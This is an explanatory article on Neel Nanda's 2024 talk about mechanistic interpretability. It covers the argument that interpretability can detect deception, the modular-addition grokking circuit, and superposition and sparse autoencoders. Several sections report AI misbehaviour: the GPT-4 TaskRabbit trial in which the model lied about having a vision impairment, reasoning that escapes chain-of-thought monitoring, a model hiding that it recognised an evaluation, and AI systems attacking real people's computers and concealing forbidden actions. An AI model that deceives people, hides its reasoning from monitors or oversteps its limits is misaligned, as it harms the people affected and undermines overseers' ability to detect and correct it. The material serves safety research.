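# Neel Nanda's "Mechanistic Interpretability: A Whirlwind Tour" (Alignment Workshop, Vienna, July 2024)

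## The talk and its argument for AI safety

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which people study a trained neural network's weights and internal activity to try to work out which algorithm it runs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations, and its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what those operations do. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights, adjusting them little by little to improve the network's outputs. The people who build a network can therefore know exactly how they trained it without knowing how it arrives at an answer.

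Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, introduced the field to safety researchers in a talk of about twenty minutes, *Mechanistic Interpretability: A Whirlwind Tour* (2024). He gave it at the Vienna Alignment Workshop, which the AI safety organisation FAR.AI held on 21 July 2024, just before the International Conference on Machine Learning. ("Alignment" is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend.) The workshop had 129 participants (Tan, 2024, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*), and Nanda shared the interpretability session with David Bau of Northeastern University. Bau had just stayed at a Zurich hotel where a computer outage left staff unable to check in guests or control the lights, and he argued that people keep practical control of a system only if they understand how it works.

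Before the talk, Nanda had written a paper that reverse-engineered a small network completely enough for its algorithm to fit on one slide. He opened with that network, which adds numbers, as proof that such understanding is possible. He then made the case for AI safety, and went on to discuss sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's internal activity into separate concepts and his team's main interest at the time. He spent the rest of the talk on audience questions. He later joined Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) in writing *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey of the field's unsolved problems. His team has since moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

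### The hypothesis and its vocabulary

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network computes at some internal point for a given input. Language models, which are networks that predict the next fragment of a text (a token), contain layers called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs. Such a layer computes an activation of the form

h = σ(Wx + b).

The layer multiplies its input x by a grid of weights W, adds some fixed numbers b, and passes each entry of the result through a simple nonlinear function σ, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, to produce the output h. Each entry of h is a *neuron*. A *feature* is a concept that the network represents, such as "royalty" or "unsafe code". Researchers have to investigate what each neuron responds to, because the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a neuron stands for a single feature, as early researchers hoped it would.

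A *circuit* is the part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation. One well-known circuit lets a language model finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers check claims about a circuit by *ablation*, which means removing or overwriting part of the computation and running the network again to see what breaks. If the explanation is right, deleting the parts in the proposed circuit should ruin performance on the task, while deleting other parts should do little harm.

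The field's core hypothesis, as Nanda put it, is that networks learn algorithms people can comprehend but have no incentive to make those algorithms legible. The reason lies in the loss, the number that training pushes down. For a language model it is roughly

L = −Σ log p(next token | text so far),

which falls when the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Only the output probabilities enter this formula. An internal method that improves the predictions lowers the loss, so training tends to keep it, whereas a clear layout of that method earns nothing. Two networks with identical outputs have identical losses, even if a researcher could read one of them in an afternoon and the other not at all.

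Nanda compared the work to recovering source code from a compiled program. A compiler translates code that a programmer wrote and understood into machine instructions. It usually discards the variable names and comments but keeps the logic, and a patient engineer can recover at least some of it. The comparison is a little generous to the field, because nobody wrote source code for the network, and a readable version may not exist.

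Lauro Langosco asked from the audience whether Nanda had ever tried to falsify the hypothesis. Nanda replied that he had no good idea how to, because when an attempt at interpretation fails, it is hard to know whether the network is unintelligible or the researchers are not skilled enough. Because failures can hardly count against the hypothesis, even though successes can support it case by case, it is better to treat it as a research bet than as an established fact about networks.

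### The argument from measurement

The safety argument starts from the same fact about the loss. Nanda argued that if developers set up a training objective badly, the best way for a model to score well is often to say false things, or to mislead its users or the researchers who operate it. To train this tendency away, developers need to measure it. Behaviour is the easiest thing to measure, but a system that is waiting for a chance to pursue different aims may behave just like one that shares its developers' aims for as long as anyone is checking. If so, developers cannot train for honesty directly, and they also cannot tell whether their other methods of preventing deception have worked. Nanda thought it very plausible that people would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as humans across the board), find that it seemed aligned, and be unable to tell whether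 it was. He considered it untenable to release such systems and hope for the best, and he did not believe that a policy of never releasing them was politically realistic. Some of the evidence would therefore have to come from inside the network.

A line of probability theory makes the step about behaviour more exact. When a system passes a set of behavioural tests, the odds that it is aligned rather than deceptive change by the factor

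P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | deceptive).

If a deceptive system would pass the tests almost as reliably as an aligned one, the ratio of their chances of passing is close to one, and the researcher learns almost nothing from the tests, however many there are. An internal measurement is more useful the further its own ratio is from one.

This version of the argument depends on how well a deceptive system could distinguish tests from real use. A system that did this poorly would sometimes reveal its deception during testing, so behavioural tests would be quite useful. Nanda's conclusion is strongest for systems more capable than any that existed in 2024, and he presented it as a concern about those systems.

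The argument also depends on whether deception would show up inside a network in a form that researchers can find. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, observed that even the circuits researchers have fully understood often look messy. Nanda agreed that models probably learn a great many rules of thumb alongside anything cleaner, and that anyone who wants to explain 99.9% of a model's performance will have to deal with all of them. He wanted a coarser understanding, such as whether a model has goals and roughly why it gave one answer rather than another. Asked why deception should belong to the part that researchers can understand and not to the messy remainder, Nanda said his intuition was that the more important something is to a model, the more dedicated circuitry it will get, and that goal-seeking is very important. He added that no one had tested this, and that he did not know whether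 any existing system had what he would call goals. If his intuition is wrong, researchers could understand much of a network and still miss deception.

Training for what one can measure has a further complication. If researchers build an internal detector for deception and penalise a model whenever the detector fires, the penalty falls equally whether the model becomes honest or its deception takes a form the detector misses. An internal measure is therefore safer as a check on a finished model than as part of the training objective.

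### The TaskRabbit worker

Nanda argued that deception was already becoming a practical matter, citing an episode from the GPT-4 system card. OpenAI published this document on the model's risks with its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It had given the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, early access to GPT-4 to test whether the model could acquire resources and replicate itself. In one trial, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked him to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked whether he was talking to a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, and then told him that it had a vision impairment.

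In Nanda's version, the evaluators told GPT-4 to get a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, and the model worked out that deceiving him would serve its goal and successfully deceived him. In the evaluators' own log, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, people play a larger part. The evaluators stated in the opening prompt that the model could not solve CAPTCHAs, and they assigned it the task of hiring a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a paid service that solves them. They also supplied a TaskRabbit login, a debit card with $250 and a fake name, Mary Brown. The model had no working web browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and pasted back the text of each page. The researcher was fairly forgiving when the model's commands were ambiguous.

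The worker opened the account easily. When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA, and in its reasoning it proposed handing the puzzle to another copy of itself. The researcher deleted that line and wrote instead that the model could not solve CAPTCHAs but its worker could. The model went back to the worker for help only after this hint, and that request prompted his question about robots. ARC Evals explain that they allowed such help at the time if a model was stuck for reasons that seemed trivial, because they wanted to explore abilities just out of reach of current models. They later stopped allowing it.

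According to the log, GPT-4 generated both the decision to make up an excuse and the story about poor eyesight, with no human edits. But the prompt had given the model a human name to use, and the evaluators withheld the exact wording of their prompts, so outsiders cannot rule out that the instructions encouraged concealment. The deception also didn't achieve much. The worker sent his answer and the model left him five stars and a 10% tip, but the CAPTCHA had expired by the time the model returned to the login page, and the researcher ended the trial.

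OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* states that the versions of GPT-4 in ARC's wider test were ineffective at replicating autonomously, and that the examples in the system card are cherry-picked to illustrate particular risks. The episode supports the narrow claim that a language model can produce a falsehood to complete a task and state that intention in its reasoning. It is weak evidence that a model could hide its aims from its developers over a long period, as the system in Nanda's argument would have to. Nanda called the case a proof of concept and said that GPT-4 did not scare him.

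### Reasoning that stays off the page

This did not scare Nanda, because the deceptive step appeared in a scratchpad that researchers could read. The worker could not see the scratchpad, which existed because the evaluators had prompted the model to reason out loud. Such written reasoning, called a chain of thought, is useful for oversight partly because a model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so on a long problem it benefits from writing down intermediate results and reading them back. As models come to do more of the work internally, they have less need to write these results down, and the text becomes a less complete record of how they reached an answer.

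By late 2026 there was direct evidence of this. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He noted that OpenAI had similarly reported that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Access to Mythos 5.2 is restricted, but the finding also applies to Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying network with extra safeguards and is available to all users (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

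A model's ability to reason silently removes the reassurance that Nanda drew from the scratchpad, which strengthens his main argument. Lindsey likewise concludes that methods for inspecting a model's activations directly have become more urgent. Silent reasoning does not imply concealment, however, and most of it is presumably as mundane as written reasoning.

One such method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in ordinary words and another copy to rebuild the activation from that description. The researchers had already used it on Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release and found cases in which the model believed that it was being evaluated but did not say so. They corroborated these cases by independent methods, because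 the training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction and does not directly require them to be true.

This bears on the weakest step in the argument from measurement. A deceptive system could pass behavioural tests reliably only if it could recognise them, and a deployed model sometimes did so without saying so. But recognising a test doesn't mean that a model behaves differently because of it, let alone that it has aims the test would expose.

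### How much Nanda claimed for interpretability

In FAR.AI's summary of the workshop, Tan writes that Nanda called interpretability "an essential cornerstone" of AI safety. Nanda's claim in the transcript is more modest. He called it "one of a small handful of tools" that could show whether a model is aligned, and said he was not claiming it was the only path. The difference affects how to judge the field. A partial understanding of networks is close to a failure if safety depends on interpretability, but it is worth having if interpretability is one source of evidence among several and catches something the other methods miss.

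Nanda took a similar position in his answers to the audience. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, had told the same workshop that AI development was on a dangerous path without formal guarantees. Nanda was sceptical that interpretability could provide such guarantees, and saw it as a source of additional evidence and an aid to other work.

That last phrase hints at a second argument, which Nanda made only briefly. The better researchers understand a system, the more easily they can see whether a safety technique has worked, improve it, and track down strange failures (his example was a search engine that gaslights its users). This argument holds even if models don't scheme and researchers can't fully explain any network, as long as looking inside a model sometimes explains a fault faster than further testing would. Two years later, much of the demand for interpretability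 at Anthropic was for help explaining such failures. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems had attacked the computer systems of real people and tried to cover up actions that were off limits, and that his team had invested significantly in finding out why. Such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which its outputs alone may not reveal.

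## Reverse-engineering a network that adds numbers

Nanda offered a network that does addition modulo 113 as proof that understanding a network is possible. It takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112, adds them, and gives the remainder after division by 113. Clock arithmetic works similarly, since three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained the network only on this task, without specifying a method.

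The network is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A lookup table, the embedding, turns each input number into a list of 128 learned values. Four attention heads then carry information from the two numbers to the position of the equals sign, where the answer has to appear. An MLP layer of 512 neurons transforms the result, and a final grid of weights converts the neurons' activations into 113 scores, or logits, one for each possible answer. The higher an answer's logit, the higher the probability the network gives it.

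There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and kept the rest for testing. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, as if it had memorised the answers. Then, after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), it started to get nearly all the unseen pairs right, although it had received no new data. Power and colleagues had reported this delayed jump in 2022 and called it *grokking*. Nanda bet that finding the network's algorithm would explain it.

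### The algorithm

The embedding places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle w_k a, where

w_k = 2πk/113,

and the network stores the point's two coordinates, cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a). With k = 1 the numbers would run round the circle in order, like the hours on a dial. With k = 14, each number is 14/113 of a turn further on than the one before. The trained network uses five such circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which the researchers call its key frequencies.

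On a circle, adding numbers means adding angles, and full turns cancel out, which takes care of the remainder. The network holds only sines and cosines, though, so it has to combine them with the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry. If α stands for the angle w_k a and β for w_k b, these are:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

According to Nanda and colleagues, the attention heads and the neurons do this work. The output weights then compare the combined angle with the angle of every candidate answer c. If γ stands for w_k c, the comparison is:

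cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ

For any given c, cos γ and sin γ are constants, so the network can store them as weights. The logit for c is a weighted sum of cos(w_k(a+b−c)) over the five frequencies, and each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is 37 modulo 113. If we measure angles in steps of 1/113 of a turn, then at frequency k = 14 the number 100 lies at 1,400 steps, which is 12 full turns and 44 steps. The number 50 lies at 6 full turns and 22 steps. Adding these angles gives step 66, ignoring full turns. The number 37 lies at the same angle, since it is at 4 full turns and 66 steps. The angles also match at the other four frequencies, so if all five have equal weight, the score for 37 is 5.

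A single frequency would pick out the right answer by only a small margin. The number 45 is 8 too high, and at k = 14 those 8 places are 112 steps, one short of a full turn, so 45 scores 0.998 on that circle. At k = 35, 45 lies almost opposite the right answer. The table shows how the five frequencies combine.

| Frequency k | 37 (correct) | 45 (8 too high) | 53 (16 too high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
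| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

If the frequencies are weighted equally, the highest-scoring wrong answer is 16 places away from the right one and gets only about half its score. The real network weights its frequencies somewhat unequally, but it relies on the same effect.

### The evidence

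The researchers' first clue was that everything in the network looked periodic. They applied a Fourier transform to the embedding, which rewrote its numbers as a sum of waves, and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any appreciable size. Later parts of the network use just five of these six. This is presumably why Nanda said that six frequencies mattered, whereas the paper's algorithm has five.

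Nanda also called the periodicity suggestive, not a proof, and later work supports his caution. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of network on ordinary text and examined how they represented the numbers from 0 to 999. The embedding of an LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger wave of period 10 than a transformer's. Yet a simple classifier did no better than chance at recovering a number's last digit from the LSTM's embedding, while it did well with the transformer's. Fu and colleagues list Nanda's paper among those that inferred modular structure from such periodicity. This criticism would be serious if the periodicity were the only evidence, but Nanda and colleagues had three other kinds.

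One piece of evidence came from the weights that connect the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. These weights could have up to 113 independent directions, but ten, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, reproduce them with an error below 0.55% of their size. The researchers then measured the neurons' activity along each of the ten directions. If the network uses the proposed algorithm, each measurement should be a multiple of cos(w_k(a+b)) or sin(w_k(a+b)), and these formulas accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance.

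Most of the neurons also had the expected form. For 433 of the 512, a formula made from sines and cosines of a single frequency, multiplied together at most two at a time, explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. When the researchers replaced all 433 activations with these formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change.

In the talk, Nanda described this prediction as putting the neurons in a "rank 6 subspace of 12,000 dimensional space", but he did not explain the figures. The 12,000 must refer to the 12,769 input pairs, because a neuron's activations on all the pairs describe it completely. The six probably counts the independent terms that one frequency allows when swapping a and b makes no difference. These would be a constant, the sum of the two cosines, the sum of the two sines, the product of the cosines, the product of the sines, and the sine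 of the sum of the two angles.

The last kind of evidence, ablation, is the most persuasive because it tests what the network depends on. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss sharply. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. The loss was already about 0.00000024, so this made no practical difference to the answers. When the researchers blocked the ten directions between the neurons and the logits, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 for a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability.

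Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All four used the same algorithm, but each had a different set of three or four key frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later explained this variation for a simpler network with no attention. Frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and the one that was strongest and best aligned in the random starting weights tends to win.

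### What happened during the delay

Once they knew the algorithm, the researchers could track how it developed during training. They took earlier versions of the network and measured how well each performed with only the key frequencies, and how much worse it performed without them. During the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the key frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, the trigonometric circuit gradually took over on the training pairs, while performance on the unseen pairs hardly changed. Performance on the unseen pairs jumped in the last phase, up to about epoch 14,000, when the network lost what it had memorised.

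Weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, seems to drive grokking. The trigonometric circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a substitute, the network never grokked. When trained on 60% or more of the pairs, it generalised at once.

This part of the result bears most directly on Nanda's safety argument. For about 8,000 epochs, the network was developing an ability that was almost invisible in its test scores. But the researchers could build their measures only because they had already reverse-engineered the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump would come. A developer who wanted a warning about an unknown ability would have neither a finished network nor an analysis of it.

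### Revisions to the account

Within months, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported a different algorithm for the same task in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained a similar network but fixed its attention, so that attention could not help to multiply the inputs. They called Nanda's algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. The direction of the midpoint from the centre still indicates the sum, but the signal weakens as the points move apart, by a factor of |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|. If the points are opposite each other, the midpoint falls on the centre and the direction is lost, so the network has to rely on its other circles. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula 75%.

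Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later questioned whether the Clock occurs at all. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they downloaded the networks that Zhong's team had trained and examined the inputs to the neurons' nonlinear function. In both the supposed Clock network and the Pizza network, they found a plain sum of one wave for a and one for b, with no products. They conclude that both networks run the same algorithm and that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

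This contradicts part of the 2023 paper, in which two of the four attention heads already do some of the multiplying. But it is compatible with the products that Nanda's team measured, because those were in the neurons' output, and a nonlinear function can create them from a sum of waves. All these accounts include the circles at the start and the comparison with each c at the end. They differ on how the network combines the two angles in between, which may still be unsettled. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) reports checks on a network without attention, which found the same trigonometric computation, and not the Pizza, under every training method that led to grokking.

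Networks with quite different designs also use broadly the same method. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, found it in a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time. This network used six frequencies for addition modulo 113. Its accuracy stayed at or above 99.4% when any one frequency was removed, but fell to 28.3% when four were removed. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes the same trigonometric products in a network that answers by generating an image.

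Networks carry out the algorithm in different ways. By changing how evenly training adjusts the neurons, Sager and colleagues spread the computation over the equivalent of 154 or 254 of a layer's 256 neurons, with nearly the same accuracy. So someone who has fully understood one of these networks knows what the next one computes, but still has to find out which neurons compute it.

### Addition in language models

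Language models are very different from a network built only to add numbers, but they contain some of the same parts. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a set of circles with a straight line for size. The models build the helix for a + b from those for a and b, which Kantamneni and Tegmark took as evidence that they use the Clock.

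In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Although it represents the months on a circle, it doesn't rotate six places around that circle, as the small network would. The researchers showed this by copying the model's internal state from the month question into an ordinary addition problem, where it tended to make the model answer 14. The addition does use waves, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than a cycle of twelve.

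They also traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in one layer. Switching these off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that layer reduced it only to 86%. For a model with eight billion weights, this is impressively close to the small-network result, though Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model gets from 14 to February. *Close enough?* (2026) also cites a different mechanism, found by Baeumel and colleagues, with separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds.

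Researchers who knew about the circles and waves in the small network knew what to look for in Llama, but they would have been wrong about how Llama counts months if they had assumed it used them in the same way.

### Could the hypothesis fail?

These results are relevant to Nanda's exchange with Lauro Langosco about falsifying the core hypothesis. As an example, Nanda said he had tried to find out how language models recall facts and had given up, blaming superposition (the idea that networks store more features than they have neurons). He did not count this against the hypothesis, because better tools might still succeed.

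Claims about particular networks are much easier to refute. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the addition algorithm was a special case of a general one, which networks would also use for tasks such as combining two ways of shuffling five objects. The paper offered nearly the same kinds of evidence as for the addition network. Keeping only the parts of the logits that the theory predicted again lowered the loss, this time by 70%. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), Stander and colleagues then refuted the general claim by studying networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions and finding a different mechanism.

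So researchers can find mistakes in their field's work, which partly answers Langosco. But the mistaken account had passed its tests, which is less comforting. An ablation can show that a network depends on certain components, but more than one algorithm may use those components, and the researchers had not ruled out the alternatives. If that can happen with a task whose inputs all fit in a small table, an explanation of a language model's motives deserves much more suspicion.

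Adam Gleave worried about messy circuits, such as the one for indirect object identification, the task behind the sentence about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues traced this circuit in 2022 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. A person could state the rule in a line (pick the name that has appeared only once), but the circuit involves 26 attention heads. Some of them take over if researchers disable others, and some make the correct answer less likely. Nanda replied that he could still reason about this circuit. He said that neither outcome would greatly surprise him for the most advanced models.

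The addition network is weak evidence on this point, because its training favoured a tidy result. It learned a single task with an exact solution, and weight decay removed most of what that solution didn't need over thousands of epochs. Deleting the parts that the explanation didn't cover slightly improved its performance. In Llama, deleting the other neurons in the layer lowered accuracy by nine percentage points, mostly on sums of two large numbers, so neurons outside the explanation were also helping the model add.

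That matters for the follow-up question of whether deception might be in the messy part. Nanda's intuition that important abilities get dedicated circuitry fits the 28 addition neurons quite well, but a model needs addition constantly and in the same form. Deception could consist of many small habits that each apply in a few situations. The addition results aren't enough to tell which is the case, and researchers have since begun studying models deliberately trained to hide a goal.

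Nanda suggested that researchers might not need to understand the whole circuit if they could recognise some of the concepts that pass through it, such as one that becomes active when the model is deceiving its operator. He did not expect this to work quite that cleanly. Researchers would also need a way to find such concepts, which do not line up with single neurons in language models as neatly as the frequencies did in this network.

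## Superposition and sparse autoencoders

An activation in a language model can contain thousands of numbers, too many for a person to interpret at once. Nanda wanted to break it into units that researchers could study one at a time and then put back together. Most neurons in the addition network were already such units, because each dealt with a single frequency. Nanda spent the rest of his talk on why the neurons of language models seemed less suitable, and on sparse autoencoders, which his team was using to look for better units.

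### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Early researchers had a decent reason to expect interpretable neurons. The nonlinear function in an MLP layer, such as a ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero), acts on each neuron separately. If a feature has its own neuron, the network can switch it off without affecting other features, which is harder when the feature is spread across many neurons. Training therefore somewhat tends to align features with neurons.

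Many neurons nevertheless turned out to be *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Nanda showed one that responded to poetry and card games. Readable neurons seemed rare. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that when OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 (1.7%).

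Nanda called *superposition* the field's best guess at the cause of polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions by giving the features almost perpendicular directions. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. In a layer of two neurons, for example, two features could lie along the diagonals, so that both neurons respond to both features even though each feature could have had its own neuron.

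The smallest useful example has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

To read out a feature, the network multiplies the activation by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A ReLU then sets the sum to zero if it is negative.

| Active features | Readout for features 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
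|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readout is perfect when one feature is active. When two are active, each reads at half strength, and when three are active, the directions cancel and the readout is zero. Packing therefore works only if features are rarely active together. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then when one is active, at least one other is active too about 2% of the time. If each is active on half of all inputs, that rises to 75%.

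The tradeoff gets much better in higher dimensions. Without any overlap, n neurons can represent n features. If features can overlap slightly, that number grows roughly as exp(C·n), where C depends on how much overlap is acceptable (see the explainer *what are polysemantic neurons*). Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If 40 other features are active at full strength, their combined interference is typically about 0.1, which a network can tolerate.

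### The linear representation hypothesis

All this assumes that features have directions in the first place. According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation x is roughly a weighted sum

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength. Most of the strengths are zero on any given input, because most concepts have nothing to do with most texts. In Nanda's example, the activation for "king" is approximately the male direction plus the royalty direction.

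Nandi Schoots asked from the audience which widely accepted assumption was most likely to turn out false. Nanda thought it extremely plausible that this hypothesis was only partly true, with "some weird non linear stuff hiding beneath". But he had not seen evidence that any of it was important, and he said most researchers would concede as much when pressed.

Some evidence came in May 2024, when Engels and colleagues reported that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, a small open model, arranged the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Intervening on these circles also changed models' answers to questions such as which day falls two days after Monday. However, Feucht later found that Llama has a circle of months but doesn't do its month sums by moving around it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a more elaborate curve to track how many characters the current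 line of text contains.

These shapes refute only the strict version of the hypothesis. A circle occupies two directions, and a network can still add it to its other features. But a single direction can only represent more or less of something, and months don't differ by degree. A tool that looks for single directions will probably find separate units for the months, and a researcher would have to compare their directions to learn that December lies next to January.

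### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of a finished language model. Its job is to find both the directions and the strengths, without any labels. It has two steps:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder first turns the activation x into a much longer list f. Each entry of f is a *latent*, which researchers hope will match one feature. The decoder then approximates x from the latents. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the decoder adds up these directions, weighted by the latents, plus a constant b_dec. This design assumes the linear representation hypothesis, so if the hypothesis is badly wrong, the SAE has the wrong form.

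Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, known as an L1 penalty, adds λ for every unit of latent activity. The example of three features in two dimensions shows why the penalty is necessary. The features' directions add up to zero, so latents of (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (6, 5, 5) all reconstruct the same activation. Their squared errors are equal, but their penalties are λ, 4λ and 16λ, so training favours the first, in which only the feature that is present is active. Researchers also have to control the length of the decoder's directions. Otherwise, the SAE could lower the penalty by halving every latent and doubling every direction, without making the latents any sparser.

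The penalty makes every active latent too weak. If a feature has strength a and its direction has length one, training minimises (a − f)² + λf, where f is the latent's activation, and the minimum is at f = a − λ/2. Nanda mentioned that researchers already had other ways of enforcing sparsity. OpenAI's SAEs, for example, kept a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input and set the rest to zero.

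The loss does not measure whether latents are meaningful. Nanda described it as a hope that training for sparsity alone would "stumble across that interpretable decomposition", if one exists. His own example shows how this could fail. Suppose the male and royalty directions are perpendicular and both have strength 1 in "king". Two separate latents would add a sparsity penalty of 2λ. One latent for "king", pointing halfway between the two directions, would rebuild the activation equally well with a penalty of √2 λ, or about 1.41λ. An SAE with latents to spare may therefore learn "king" as a single concept, even if the language model builds it from two. Someone could interpret that latent easily and still be wrong about how the model works.

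SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly, and the error is worse than the usual figures suggested. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replace a model's activations at one layer with the output of one of the best SAEs, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers tended to obscure this by reporting the rise in loss on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks no worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, but it undoes far more training. Nanda replied that this seemed true, although the conversion into computing power was difficult, and that the field did not know how to evaluate SAE quality. In the talk, he had also asked for better evaluations.

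### Scaling and steering

Nanda's optimism was based largely on results from the two months before the workshop. OpenAI had trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations, and Anthropic had trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million. Nanda judged that the technique "kind of works" at this scale.

Nanda was particularly struck by a latent in Claude for unsafe code. It was active on insecure programs, but also on pictures of browser warnings that a website was unsafe. Program text and a screenshot have little in common on the surface, so the latent seems to track something fairly abstract. We can't tell from a few striking examples whether it is active on all unsafe code.

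Researchers can also use a latent to change what the model does, which they call *steering*. They add a multiple of the latent's direction to the activation,

x → x + c·dᵢ,

and let the model continue from there. Anthropic did this with a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and in May 2024 it let the public talk to the resulting "Golden Gate Claude" for a day. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

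Nanda considered this really good validation that SAEs were finding structure that the model uses, though not yet proof. It does rule out the possibility that the latent merely correlates with mentions of the bridge and has no effect on the output. But the researchers had set the latent to ten times its highest natural value, and the model's behaviour under such a large change reveals less about what the latent does in ordinary text. Nanda also pointed to work by Sam Marks and colleagues, who traced circuits between latents in a small model and used them to remove gender cues from a classifier of professions.

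SAEs were hard to train, which kept many researchers outside the large companies from using them. Nanda's team was about to release hundreds of them for Gemma 2, a family of Google models with public weights, and he invited the audience to apply for early access. The collection, Gemma Scope, came out at the end of July 2024 with more than 400 SAEs, with over 30 million latents in total. People can browse them on the website Neuronpedia.

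Others in the field felt the same way. In a July 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, the author wrote that superposition would have been the most important open problem a year earlier, but that work on SAEs had since made very significant progress on it. The author thought it was time to ask what other obstacles remained.

### The dispute over neurons in 2026

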